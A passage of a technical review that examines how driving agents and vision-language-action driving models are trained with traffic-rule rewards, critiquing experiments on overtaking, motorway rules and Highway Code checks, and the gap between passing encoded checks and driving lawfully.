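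Qin suggests that the variety of obstacles made it hard for DreamerV3 to recognise them and predict what would happen. The reward may also have contributed to the car turning back too early. The full penalty applies again once the car starts a new curve more than 10 metres beyond the obstacle. At 3.5 metres from the lane centre, the car would then lose 35 points instead of 3.5 over the next 10 metres. An agent unsure where the obstacle ended might turn back too soon to avoid this larger penalty, although one that knew exactly would have no reason to turn back before passing it, since a crash forfeits the 60 points. Training with a longer reduced-penalty zone would be a simple test of this.

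The successful runs Qin presents are more encouraging. In one, the obstacle was near the side of the road, and the car passed without breaking any of the three rules. In another, the obstacle was near the middle, and the car limited how far it moved over. The agent had apparently learned to adjust its swerve to the obstacle's position, as one would hope with a penalty that grows with distance. But these are individual examples, and the researchers do not report how often the agent made such adjustments.

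### How lawful the driving was

A run can succeed without being lawful. The finishing score is 1 if the car returns to its lane and reaches the end, even if it drove on the pavement to pass the obstacle or spent most of the 80 metres in the oncoming lane. Qin plots compliance with each rule for selected runs, on a scale where 1 means full compliance. But neither the thesis nor the paper reports the average length of a crossing, how many crossings were unnecessary or how often the car left the road.

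The higher scores do imply that the agent with the switch hit fewer obstacles, since the car has to get past the obstacle to score. The switch could have improved or worsened compliance with the other two rules. It lowers the penalty for breaking them, which could easily lead to longer or more frequent crossings.

The experiment also leaves out the main danger of the manoeuvre. The scene descriptions include the starting point, obstacle, weather and planned path, but no oncoming traffic. The rulebook has no rule about giving way, and the switch does not check whether the other lane is clear. The agent could not slow down to let an oncoming car pass, even if it saw one. It learned only to drive around an obstacle and return.

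The test scenes all have an obstacle and include no cases where crossing would be wrong, so they don't test whether the agent would stay behind a slow tractor or a queue at a red light. The switch depends only on the distance to the obstacle, so it turns on even if the car has enough room to pass inside its lane. To teach the agent when not to cross, the researchers would have to add scenes with tractors and queues, keep the full penalty in those scenes and let the agent control its speed. They could then count wrongful crossings as well as successful ones.

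### Stated limits and later work

Bogdoll and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the agent's choices to a few fixed distances and used ground truth to operate the switch, though they think a separate module could replace the ground truth. They also expect that adding more rules and situations would take extensive engineering. Qin adds that the results may not hold at higher speeds. Qin also chose the size of the switch's zone largely from intuition and experience, and proposes learning the zone from data.

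The paper and the thesis differ in ways that would affect a replication. In the paper, the agents with direct control have three settings each for acceleration and turning, while in the thesis they have five (−1 to 1 in steps of 0.5). The published code should help resolve such differences. There seems to be no independent replication so far.

Bogdoll's doctoral dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), places the experiment in a larger programme of generating unusual traffic scenes, detecting what is unusual in them and handling it. The detection method learns what normal traffic looks like from unlabelled camera and laser data, then searches for objects that do not fit. Such a detector might replace ground truth for strange objects on the road. It would be less suitable for a parked van, which is a normal sight, because the legal question is whether the van is stationary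 and blocks the lane.

Later projects on traffic rules have used other kinds of reward. Huang and colleagues train on each rule separately, so they need no weights between rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* scores a rule −1 when the car breaks it, 1 when the car keeps it and 0 when the rule does not apply. An exception written into a rule's conditions would therefore remove the penalty instead of reducing it to a tenth.

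## Learning to foresee violations of motorway rules

Motion planners usually look only a few seconds ahead, so a car can follow a lawful plan into a position where it has to break a rule. Huang and colleagues studied this problem on German motorways with a planner that looks two seconds ahead. They trained a network to estimate how well the car will comply with a rule in the future, and the planner uses this estimate to choose a trajectory.

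### Where a two-second plan goes wrong

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) comes up behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s (79 km/h), with a no-overtaking sign 200 metres ahead. To get from a safe gap behind the lorry to a safe gap in front of it, the car has to gain about 70 metres on it. This takes almost nine seconds, in which the car covers more than 260 metres.

A two-second plan covers only 60 metres, so pulling out looks lawful. By the time the plan reaches the sign, the car is beside the lorry. It can carry on past the sign, which is illegal, or brake hard and try to get back behind the lorry, where another vehicle may have closed the gap. Similarly, if the blocked car needs four seconds to pass the van, a two-second plan can end with the car still in the middle of the oncoming lane.

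Planning further ahead is harder because the planner has to predict what other drivers will do. Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, measured how quickly such predictions get worse. They trained neural networks on the highD recordings to forecast, from the last 1.6 seconds of driving, whether a vehicle would break a rule at any moment in the next four seconds. They tested three rules:

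- Drivers exceeded the speed limit in 36.65% of all time steps. The forecasts were most accurate for this rule and hardly worsened over the four seconds, since motorway speeds change slowly.
- Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead in 11.47% of time steps. The forecasts were good at first but became less reliable the further ahead they looked.
- Drivers braked unnecessarily in 0.02% of time steps. The networks could not foresee this more than about two seconds ahead, which is unsurprising, because unnecessary braking has no visible cause.

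The networks predicted violations of the safe-distance rule better than a program that first predicted each vehicle's path and then checked it against the rule. They did better when given the robustness of each condition in the rule than when given only positions and speeds. A rule's formula is therefore useful for predicting violations as well as detecting them.

### A value function as a forecast

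These networks predict what a driver will do, but a planner needs predictions of what would follow from each of its options. A critic can learn to make them. If the reward at each step is the robustness of a traffic rule, the critic's estimate V forecasts compliance with that rule.

In an invented example, a car earns 1 point for each 0.1-second step in which it obeys the rule and loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks it. Pulling out leads to three seconds of illegal overtaking, starting five seconds from now, while staying behind the lorry leads to none. Both options score the same during the two-second plan, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted score for pulling out is about 31 points lower. A planner that takes V into account will therefore stay behind the lorry, even though the sign is far beyond the end of its plan.

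### One planning cycle

Huang and colleagues replace the policy network, or actor, with a conventional motion planner, which uses the critic's output as its cost.

At the start of a cycle, the program gives the critic a description of the scene, including the distance to the sign if the sign is close enough. The planner then generates possible trajectories for the next two seconds. For the car behind the lorry, these might include keeping its speed and pulling out, or slowing down and staying in lane. The critic estimates how much compliance each trajectory would lead to. The planner assigns higher costs to trajectories with lower estimates and picks the one with the lowest cost.

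As the car drives, the program calculates the rule's robustness and uses it as the reward. If the outcome is worse than the critic's estimate, training lowers the estimate for the states that led to that outcome. The next time the car approaches a sign in the left lane, pulling out therefore has a lower estimated value.

This design makes the car's behaviour easier to inspect than an actor network would, because an engineer can compare the scores of the trajectories that the planner rejected. It also limits the car to trajectories that its planner can generate. A weakness is that the planner picks the trajectory with the best estimate, which tends to be one whose value the critic overestimates. More training usually reduces such errors, but only in situations that the car has encountered often.

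### What the motorway experiment found

The rulebook requires a vehicle to keep a safe distance from the one ahead, obey no-overtaking signs and drive no faster than traffic on the left. Huang and colleagues took 100 scenarios from highD, added no-overtaking signs and trained for 20,000 steps on each rule, half as many as in the blocked-lane experiment.

The results for the sign are value maps, which show the critic's estimate at different positions on the road. With the learned critic, the car begins to avoid the violation about 70 metres before the sign, compared with about 50 metres with the baseline.

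The result is in the right direction, but the gain is small. At 30 m/s, the car covers 20 metres in two thirds of a second. Seventy metres is only slightly more than the 60 metres a two-second plan covers at this speed, and far less than the 260 metres the car needs to overtake the lorry. The extra warning helps more at lower speeds. At 20 m/s, 70 metres gives the car 3.5 seconds.

The comparison is also uneven because the critic's input includes the sign from 100 metres away, while the baseline detects it only at 50 metres. The baseline reacts as soon as it detects the sign, so some or all of the difference may come from the critic's longer range instead of from learning. A fair test would give both the same range. That range should also be longer, because no critic can foresee a violation at a sign missing from its input. A digital map could supply the positions of permanent signs kilometres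 ahead.

The training curves are mixed. For the safe distance, the critic's explained variance rose to about 0.9, where 1 would mean that it predicted all the variation in the actual returns. Meanwhile, the average reward per episode fell from about 300 to 150. This doesn't prove that the car broke the rule more often. The reward would also fall if the car followed more closely but still legally, since robustness rewards unnecessary distance, or if episodes ended sooner. A count of violations would show whether the car broke the rule more often, but Huang and colleagues report only the maps and the curves.

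Learning also went well for the sign but was unstable for the rule on passing traffic to the left, possibly because this rule depends on the speeds of vehicles in other lanes, which the car can't control. Its exceptions also begin and end at fixed speeds, so a legal manoeuvre can become a violation even if the car's own driving doesn't change.

Another problem is that the drivers in the recordings never saw the inserted signs, so they keep overtaking after passing them. On a real road, drivers would start moving back to the right before the sign, leaving fewer gaps on the right. The real manoeuvre may therefore be harder than the simulated one.

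### Why the priority order remains untested

Huang and colleagues put their three rules in order but trained on one rule at a time, so they never trained the critic to weigh one rule against another. Rules can conflict. For example, a car beside the lorry shortly before the sign may have only a short gap behind the lorry to move into. Moving into it would break the safe-distance rule, because the three-second grace period applies only when another driver cuts in. Since staying in the left lane would break the overtaking ban, only the priority order can determine which rule the car should break.

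A planner could combine the three critics by comparing trajectories on the most important rule first, with a tolerance for small differences. But each critic has learned to predict what happens when the planner follows only that critic's rule. The overtaking critic may rate a position before the sign as safe because its planner would later merge into any gap, however short. This forecast is wrong if the combined planner doesn't merge into short gaps. The critics would have to train together, with the planner following the full order of rules throughout.

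### A flaw in the safe-distance reward

Robustness can also give an agent the wrong incentive when the rule has conditions. The robustness of the safe-distance rule is the larger of the margin on the gap and the negative of the margin on the condition that a vehicle is in front in the same lane. Gressenbuch and Althoff define the margin for "in front" as the gap between the two vehicles.

The table applies these definitions to two vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, for which the minimum gap is about 11.1 metres. It assumes that the other conditions hold by a comfortable margin.

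| Gap (m) | Gap minus minimum (m) | Robustness of the rule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 8 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 5.5 | −5.6 | −5.5 |
| 3 | −8.1 | −3 |
| 1 | −10.1 | −1 |

As the car gets closer, the score worsens until the gap is half the minimum, then improves. This is consistent with the definition of robustness as the smallest change that would alter the verdict. At a gap of one metre, the car would have to move forward only one metre for the other vehicle to no longer be in front, but on the road that would be a collision.

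A separate collision penalty would normally stop an agent from exploiting this flaw, but the rule's reward would still push a tailgating car in the wrong direction. The flaw disappears if the program treats conditions such as "in front" as true or false and keeps a graded margin only for the gap.

### Rules as inputs and as rewards

Some of the same researchers had earlier trained an agent without a planner. In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning* (Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues, 2023), the agent controls steering and acceleration directly in 19,366 scenarios from highD. It receives the scene as a graph whose nodes stand for vehicles and whose connections carry their relative positions. It also receives the current robustness of the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits, and earns a reward based on the same three values.

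Training had four stages. In one version, the agent first drove to a goal 70 metres ahead with at most one other vehicle on the road. The next stages allowed up to 10, 20 and then 30 vehicles, moved the goal to 100 metres and finally placed it in a random lane. A second version used full traffic from the start and varied only the task.

Without the rules, the second version reached a positive average reward about 6,000 episodes sooner than an agent that began with the final task. By the end, though, the two agents earned similar rewards, and the one with staged training collided slightly more often. Adding the rules made transitions between stages smoother and helped the agent reach its goal more often in the final stage. Collisions became slightly more frequent in one version and stayed about the same in the other.

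Surprisingly, the reward for safe distance did not reduce collisions, perhaps because it was small compared with the reward for reaching the goal. Peiss and colleagues scale robustness so that 1 corresponds to 200 metres of distance or about 69 m/s of speed, then multiply it by 0.02. An agent that follows 5 metres too closely throughout a six-second episode loses 0.075 points compared with one that keeps exactly the minimum distance, and one that exceeds the speed limit by 10 m/s for the whole episode loses about 0.43 points. Reaching the goal earns 4 points. The rules may therefore have helped more by giving the agent extra information than by changing its reward. Training an agent that received the robustness values only as inputs would have shown which mattered.

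The discount factor also limits how far ahead this agent looks. It is 0.99 for each step of 0.04 seconds, so a penalty 2.8 seconds away counts for half its size, and one nine seconds away, roughly the time needed to pass the lorry, counts for about a tenth. The results show that the rules helped the agent learn to drive, but they do not include rates of rule violations, so they do not show whether it drove more lawfully.

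### Penalising risk before a collision

Designers can also write the warning into the reward by hand. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm et al.) adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to something. One part of the penalty uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. Another uses the distance the car would need to stop if it accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently.

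For the blocked car approaching the van at 4 m/s, this stopping distance is about 5.7 metres. If the car is heading straight for the van, the formula gives a risk of 0.06 at that distance, 0.41 at half of it and 1 on contact. The fixed clearances also make the risk depend on how wide the sideways gap is. When the front of the car draws level with the back of the van, the risk is almost 1 for a gap of five centimetres and almost 0 for a gap of one metre.

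The researchers tested the reward in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, first without and then with the risk penalty. A density of 1 means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

| Traffic density | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 |
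| 1.0 | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two fifths, but an increase in runs where the car left the road offset between 38% and 54% of this gain. A likely cause is that the risk penalty covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road. The agent learns to move away from other vehicles, and its distance to the lane centre gives it only a weak signal before it leaves the road. It had no good reason to prefer leaving the road to colliding, because the penalty for leaving the road was 50 points, more than for a collision at any speed below the maximum.

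The reward follows the structure of rulebooks, with traffic rules at the top of the levels that apply during driving, but in practice it is a weighted sum. The agent loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a rule and earns 1 point for each step at top speed. It loses 0.125 points for each step it stands still, because it is below its desired speed. If the penalty for running a red light were a single point, the agent would lose more by waiting for more than eight steps. This fault could not appear in the experiment because the junctions had no lights. The agent also had little opportunity to break a speed limit, since its top speed was only 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

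### Limits instead of rewards

Each of these designs lets an agent break a rule if the reward gained elsewhere outweighs the penalty. *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, 2022) instead encodes traffic rules as constraints and tests the method on recorded motorway traffic. This kind of training seeks the policy with the highest return among those whose average violation stays below a limit. The designer sets that limit instead of a penalty weight, and a limit is easier to explain to a regulator. However, a policy can stay below the limit on average and still commit a few serious violations among many lawful trips.

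*No More Traffic Tickets* (2025) argues that developers should provide the rules explicitly and in one place, and use formal methods to ensure that cars obey them. A learned forecast can't ensure this, because it can be wrong in any situation that was rare in training. A car that keeps a conventional planner could use both approaches. A formal check could remove every trajectory that breaks a rule within the next two seconds, and a learned critic could then choose among the rest according to what is likely to happen afterwards. An error by the critic could still leave the car with no lawful trajectory, so the planner would also need a fallback. Before pulling out to overtake a lorry, for example, it would need a safe way to drop back behind the lorry.

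## Fine-tuning a large driving model on Highway Code checks

The agents described so far learned to drive from scratch, usually with facts from a simulator or a recording. Many newer driving models start from a large network that can already interpret images and text. In November 2026 Dagda and colleagues fine-tuned such a model with rewards from three checks based on the UK Highway Code. Compliance rose sharply, but it is unclear from the published figures how much of the rise came from the rules.

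### From images and text to throttle and steering

A vision-language-action model takes images and text as input and outputs driving commands, often with a written explanation. The model in this experiment builds on Qwen3-VL, an open model with about two billion parameters. It receives a picture from a front-facing camera, a text description of the car's speed and other measurements, and an instruction such as "turn left". A small network converts the model's internal representation of these inputs into a throttle setting from 0 to 1 and a steering setting from −1 to 1. The model generates the explanation word by word through a separate output.

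The researchers trained the model first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate an expert, a conventional program that drove through several CARLA towns. It learned from about 20,000 images to reproduce the program's commands, along with explanations generated automatically from sensor data and scene descriptions.

A driving model can write a sensible explanation and still plan an unsafe action. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models on real driving scenes, with pedestrians and stationary cars inserted directly in the tested car's path. Two of the models write out their reasoning before planning a path. When a pedestrian appeared, both usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but most of the planned paths still led to a collision. Dagda and colleagues' reward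 scores only throttle and steering, so it does nothing to keep the explanation consistent with the action.

### Comparing several actions in the same scene

Group-based methods do without a critic. For each image, the training program samples several actions, scores them and compares each score with the group's mean:

advantage of an action = its reward − mean reward of the group

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dagda and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes the difference between an action's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GDPO does this separately for the rule reward and the imitation penalty, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. Dr. GRPO uses the difference without dividing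 it.

The division matters most when all the sampled actions are about equally good. If their rewards differ by only a few thousandths of a point, GRPO inflates the differences until they count as much as the difference between yielding and not yielding in another scene. This can limit how much a weak model improves. In Applied Intuition's *NoRD*, another driving model, GRPO improved a weak starting policy by 0.67%, while Dr. GRPO improved it by 11.68%.

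If all the actions sampled for a scene get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scene. Theodoridis and colleagues measured how often this happens with ReCogDrive, one of the models they tested, on 300 scenes with a hazard inserted in the car's path. Even with a group of 32 sampled paths per scene, the rewards differed in only 26.3% of the groups, and only 1.3% of the groups would have reinforced a safe path. The model could not learn hard braking this way because its sampled paths almost never included it. The researchers instead trained it to imitate artificial examples of braking. Showing the model the hazard raised the share of safe paths by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points afterwards.

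### The three checks

To find out which rules apply, Dagda and colleagues use a second vision-language model, whose weights stay frozen. It turns each image into a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. A logic program then uses these facts to select the checks and set their thresholds:

- **Speed (rule 125).** The car must not exceed the lowest of four speeds, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
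- **Following distance (rule 126).** The required gap is a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and type of vehicle.
- **Yielding (rules H1 and H2).** The car must begin to slow down for pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross a road it is turning into or out of, for pedestrians at zebra crossings, for pedestrians and cyclists at parallel crossings, and for pedestrians at a light-controlled crossing when the car's own light is red.

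The distance check uses only the largest factor, so it requires no more room for fog on a wet road than for the worse of the two conditions alone. The yielding check requires the car to start slowing, not to stop. It applies to red lights only when a pedestrian is there, so a car that runs a red light at an empty crossing can pass all three checks. No check covers lane markings, so only the imitation penalty would reduce the blocked car's reward for crossing the solid line.

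For each sampled action, a simple model of vehicle motion predicts the car's state a short time later, and the program applies the checks to that prediction. Each active rule, meaning one that applies to the scene, scores 1 if the car keeps it and −1 if not. The full reward is:

reward = average score of the active rules + 0.05 × share of active rules kept − squared difference from the expert's action

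### One scene with four actions

In this invented example, a car is driving at 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) on a wet street towards a zebra crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. Another vehicle is 12 metres ahead. The four speed thresholds are 13.4, 9, 11 and 13.4 m/s, so the limit is the lowest, 9 m/s. The base following distance of 10 metres is multiplied by 1.5 for the wet road, so the car should be 15 metres behind the other vehicle. The expert lifts off the throttle completely and steers straight ahead. All four sampled actions also steer straight, and the program looks half a second ahead.

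| Throttle | Speed | Distance | Yielding | Rule reward | Imitation penalty | Total | Advantage (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.32 | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.49 | −1.49 | −1.00 |

Training mainly pushes the model towards lifting off the throttle, which is correct. But because the worst action lowers the mean reward, training also slightly favours a throttle of 0.2, which holds the car's speed and fails to yield.

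The distance check does not affect which action the model chooses, because every action fails it. The car is three metres too close, and lifting off the accelerator for half a second changes the gap by only centimetres. A graded score such as robustness would give the model some credit for widening the gap. Yielding is easier to learn because the car passes that check as soon as it begins to slow.

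The Highway Code's hierarchy of road users, rules H1 and H2, gives more responsibility to those who can do more harm. The reward has no such hierarchy. An action that yields to the pedestrian but follows too closely earns 0.37 from the rules, the same as one that keeps its distance but ignores the pedestrian. Yielding also counts for less in complicated scenes, since passing the yielding check instead of failing it is worth 2.05 points if no other rule applies, but only 0.68 if all three do. A rulebook would put yielding first in both cases.

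### Results

The researchers tested the models on about 3,600 simulated images held out from training. They repeated the reinforcement learning with three random seeds, starting each time from the same supervised model. The rule scores in the table are averages over the frames in which a rule applied. The throttle error is the average difference from the expert, as a percentage of full throttle.

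| Measure | Supervised only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate (%) | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Throttle error (%) | 47.4 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The overall pass rates of the three variants are too close to rank, since each has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Dr. GRPO did clearly better only on yielding. It also trained without the penalty that kept the other two close to the supervised model, so leaving out the division may not explain its better result on yielding.

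Following distance barely improved. The supervised model scored 0.7468, GRPO scored 0.7848 and the other two models scored 0.7975. The smallest whole numbers that fit these scores are 20, 17 and 16 violations in 79 frames. If those are the real counts, the best models had four fewer violations than the supervised model. Dagda and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the behaviour of other vehicles, which the car can't control. The short prediction and the yes-or-no score may be just as important.

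Dr. GRPO also made the model more cautious. On straight roads, braking made up 38.7% of its actions, against about 30% for the other variants, and it accelerated in about 4% of cases instead of 10%. The model has no brake output, so "braking" must mean a throttle low enough to slow the car. All three checks favour slower driving and none penalises needless slowing, so only the imitation penalty discourages it. The test does not show whether the extra braking was necessary.

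One of the largest gains is doubtful for another reason. The supervised model passed the speed check on 43.6% of roads labelled icy, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. But the recordings cover clear and rainy weather, so these roads were probably wet and mislabelled by the frozen model. The driving model may have learned to slow down in response to labelling errors, and the test counts this as compliance because it uses the same labels and checks as training.

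The test was also open-loop. The model predicted only a few steps from each recorded image, so the results are weak evidence of how it would drive a whole journey. By contrast, *CLEAR* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for similar models in closed-loop CARLA simulations. Earlier models trained by imitation had failed every route on a benchmark of long routes, and the closed-loop training improved all the reported measures.

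### Which rule taught what

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. They base this on an ablation experiment, in which they retrained the Dr. GRPO model leaving out one rule at a time and measured how often it broke each of the three.

| Rules in the reward | Yielding violations (%) | Speed violations (%) | Distance violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
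| All three | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| No yielding rule | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| No speed rule | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| No distance rule | 4.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Without the yielding rule, yielding violations rise from 0 to 6.1%. They also rise to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the reward still includes the yielding rule in both cases.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the published figures don't fit a single denominator. The full Dr. GRPO model's distance score of 0.7975 implies violations in 10.1% of the frames in which the rule applied, but the ablation figure is 5.9%. The model's overall violation rate is 2.4%, and almost all of that must come from following distance, since the model scored perfectly on the other two rules. The 5.9% can't be a share of the same total as the 2.4%, because one rule can't account for more violations than all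 three together.

If the yielding figures are shares of the frames in which the car had to yield, the supervised model failed in all of those frames and the model trained without the yielding rule failed in 6.1% of them. About 94% of the improvement would then have come without any reward for yielding.

If these rates are shares of the total used for the overall rate, yielding cases can make up at most about 7% of that total, because the supervised model failed all of them and its overall violation rate was 7.1%. A rate of 6.1% would then mean that the model still failed most yielding cases without the yielding rule, which fits the researchers' conclusion. But a rate of 5.4% would mean that it also failed most of them with the yielding rule and without the speed rule.

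Neither reading supports the conclusion for yielding. The rules may reinforce one another, since all of them reward slowing down. But the averaging makes the result more puzzling, because removing one rule gives each remaining rule more weight, which should have made yielding easier to learn. The conclusion fits following distance better, because those violations rise to 8.0% only when the distance rule is missing. The speed violation rates are too low throughout to support a conclusion.

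The imitation penalty may explain much of the improvement. The supervised model's throttle error had a mean of 47.4% and a root mean square of 48.3%, so it was almost the same size in every image. One possible cause is that the throttle stayed near the middle of its range in every scene. A car driven like that would never slow for a pedestrian, and any training that brought it closer to the expert would help. The ablation always left two rules in the reward, so a run with the imitation penalty and no rules is needed to show how much the rules add.

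### Training perception with rule scores

A driving reward cannot correct perception errors in a frozen model. In an earlier project, *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) used rule scores to train perception itself, fine-tuning an object detector in CARLA. They scored four rules from a rulebook, on collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress, but did not use the priorities among them.

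A hand-written controller uses the detector's output to set the car's acceleration. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, this controller breaks none of the four rules if its information is correct, so a violation indicates a perception error. When a wrong detection leads to a violation, the program replaces it with the correct one and trains the detector on that, with a weight that increases with the violation score. Missing a vehicle directly ahead therefore counts much more than missing one on the other side of the street.

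The table shows the total violation scores on a new map, where lower is better. All the training took place in clear weather.

| Training reward | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Rule scores | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 |

These totals add squared speeds to metres, so their exact size means little, but the collision score alone fell from 303.6 to 47.4 in fog. In clear weather, the detector trained on rule scores recognised 84% of the objects ahead in the car's lane, compared with 54% for the one trained on accuracy. For all other objects, it recognised 58%, compared with 66%. That is a reasonable trade for this controller, which only needs information about what is ahead in its lane. The blocked car also needs to detect oncoming traffic, and rules that ignore the oncoming lane would not train the detector to do that.

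### Red lights and solid lines

Other projects in 2026 rewarded driving agents for obeying specific rules, with mixed results. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* at first penalized a small simulated agent for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. The agent stopped too early when this distance was long, and learned to break the rule without being penalized when it was short. The researchers then placed an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the car had to stop, so that obeying the rule became ordinary car-following.

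*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge. The model gives a planned path a legality score of 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither. These scores rank the two violations but allow no exceptions, so the blocked car would lose half a point for lawfully crossing the line to pass a parked van. The judge matched the reference labels in 97.6% of cases, though those labels came from a larger model, not from lawyers.

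Chen and colleagues then used the judge to fine-tune a driving model with eight billion parameters. Training on a standard benchmark's gated score alone produced a driving score of 55.0 in closed-loop CARLA tests. Adding the legality score and a score for following the route raised the driving score to 57.1 and the share of successful runs from 25.0% to 27.2%. The benefit of the legality score is unknown because they added both scores at once and did not report how often the cars broke the law.

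In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model by imitation, without a reward. They gave rare braking and starting manoeuvres more weight and made the model predict the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The planned path overshot the line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Measuring both errors shows whether a model has learned to recognise red lights better or merely to stop more often, whereas the Highway Code checks measure only failures to slow down.

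*DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, gives the clearest figures on a rule reward. The team applied the reward to a small policy that receives exact positions and traffic-light states. A camera-based model later learns to copy this policy's driving. Adding a red-light reward cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light, but it also lowered the policy's scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six nuPlan test settings. NuPlan does not deduct points for running a red light, so a policy that stops loses progress without gaining any points. The team's main results come from a version of the policy trained without the red-light reward.

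## Whether a high rule score means lawful driving

A policy can become more lawful and score worse, as *DriveZero* shows. It can also score well and drive unlawfully. Saying that a car "complies" with the law can mean three things, each harder to establish than the last:

- The car passes the encoded check, so its violation score is zero.
- The car keeps the rule as a lawyer would read it in that situation.
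- The car drives lawfully over whole journeys, which involve many rules at once, including some that nobody has encoded.

Experiments with rule rewards have mostly measured whether the car passes the check.

### Passing the check but breaking the rule

Testing an agent with the same check used to train it hides any mistake in the check. If a program checks only whether the car's centre has crossed a solid line, an agent may learn to cut bends with almost half the car over the line, and a test with the same program will report full compliance. The doubtful gains on roads labelled icy show that the Highway Code experiment had this weakness.

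A second check, written separately from the text of the law, could expose such mistakes, but only if testers look beyond the total score. Chang and colleagues changed how their program sorts nearby vehicles into those ahead, to the left and to the right. Agreement with human judgement rose only from 80.97% to 81.63%, and the preferred trajectory changed in only 23 comparisons, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251. A regulator who wants to know which rule a car broke could therefore get different answers from two programs with almost the same overall accuracy.

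Even a correct rule check gives the wrong result if it receives the wrong facts. For example, if a car's cameras miss a roadworks sign, Jian and colleagues' system for Chinese law does not retrieve the lower speed limit, and the car gets a perfect score for passing the workers at the normal speed limit. An agent trained on ground truth may not encounter such errors until it drives on a real road.

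Exceptions can also apply in the wrong place. A car that has learned the British exception for stationary vehicles might pass a stopped American school bus, because the bus is stationary and blocks the lane, and the oncoming lane may be clear. American drivers must wait while the bus's red lights are flashing. The violation score would still be zero, because the check doesn't include the flashing lights and all the conditions it does include are met. Jian and colleagues cite a 2025 recall report on school bus violations by Waymo's driverless taxis, though those violations may have had a different cause.

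### Missing rules and excessive caution

A car can follow every encoded rule and still break the law. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules, which they describe as the most extensive formalized set so far. The rules cover collisions, clearance, speed, position on the road, progress and comfort, but not traffic lights, right of way or indicators. An agent that ran every red light without coming close to anyone could still get a perfect score.

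Missing rules can also make a car too cautious. Xiao and colleagues tested a planner on a version of the blocked lane, with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who had just got out of it. Their rulebook ranked lane keeping above a minimum speed and had no rule about reaching the destination. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle because stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule. The researchers called this undesirable and manually relaxed the lane-keeping rule to let the car pass, which went against their own ranking. They suggest adding a rule about reaching the goal, ranked above lane keeping but below the speed limit and staying on the road. In Germany, that would rank progress above obeying a solid line that may still be binding.

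A car can also break the law by stopping. Jian and colleagues cite press reports of a Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and held up emergency crews, and of a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu that stopped inside a junction and caused long queues. Checks that cover only speed, following distance and yielding would not flag either car.

Small failure rates also add up over a journey. The best model in the Highway Code experiment passed 97.6% of its checks. If a car passed each of 100 independent situations at that rate, it would complete only about 9% of journeys without a violation. To complete 99% without a violation, it would need a pass rate of about 99.99% per situation. Real violations cluster, so the exact figures would differ, but a pass rate on single images is weak evidence of how lawfully a car would drive over a whole journey.

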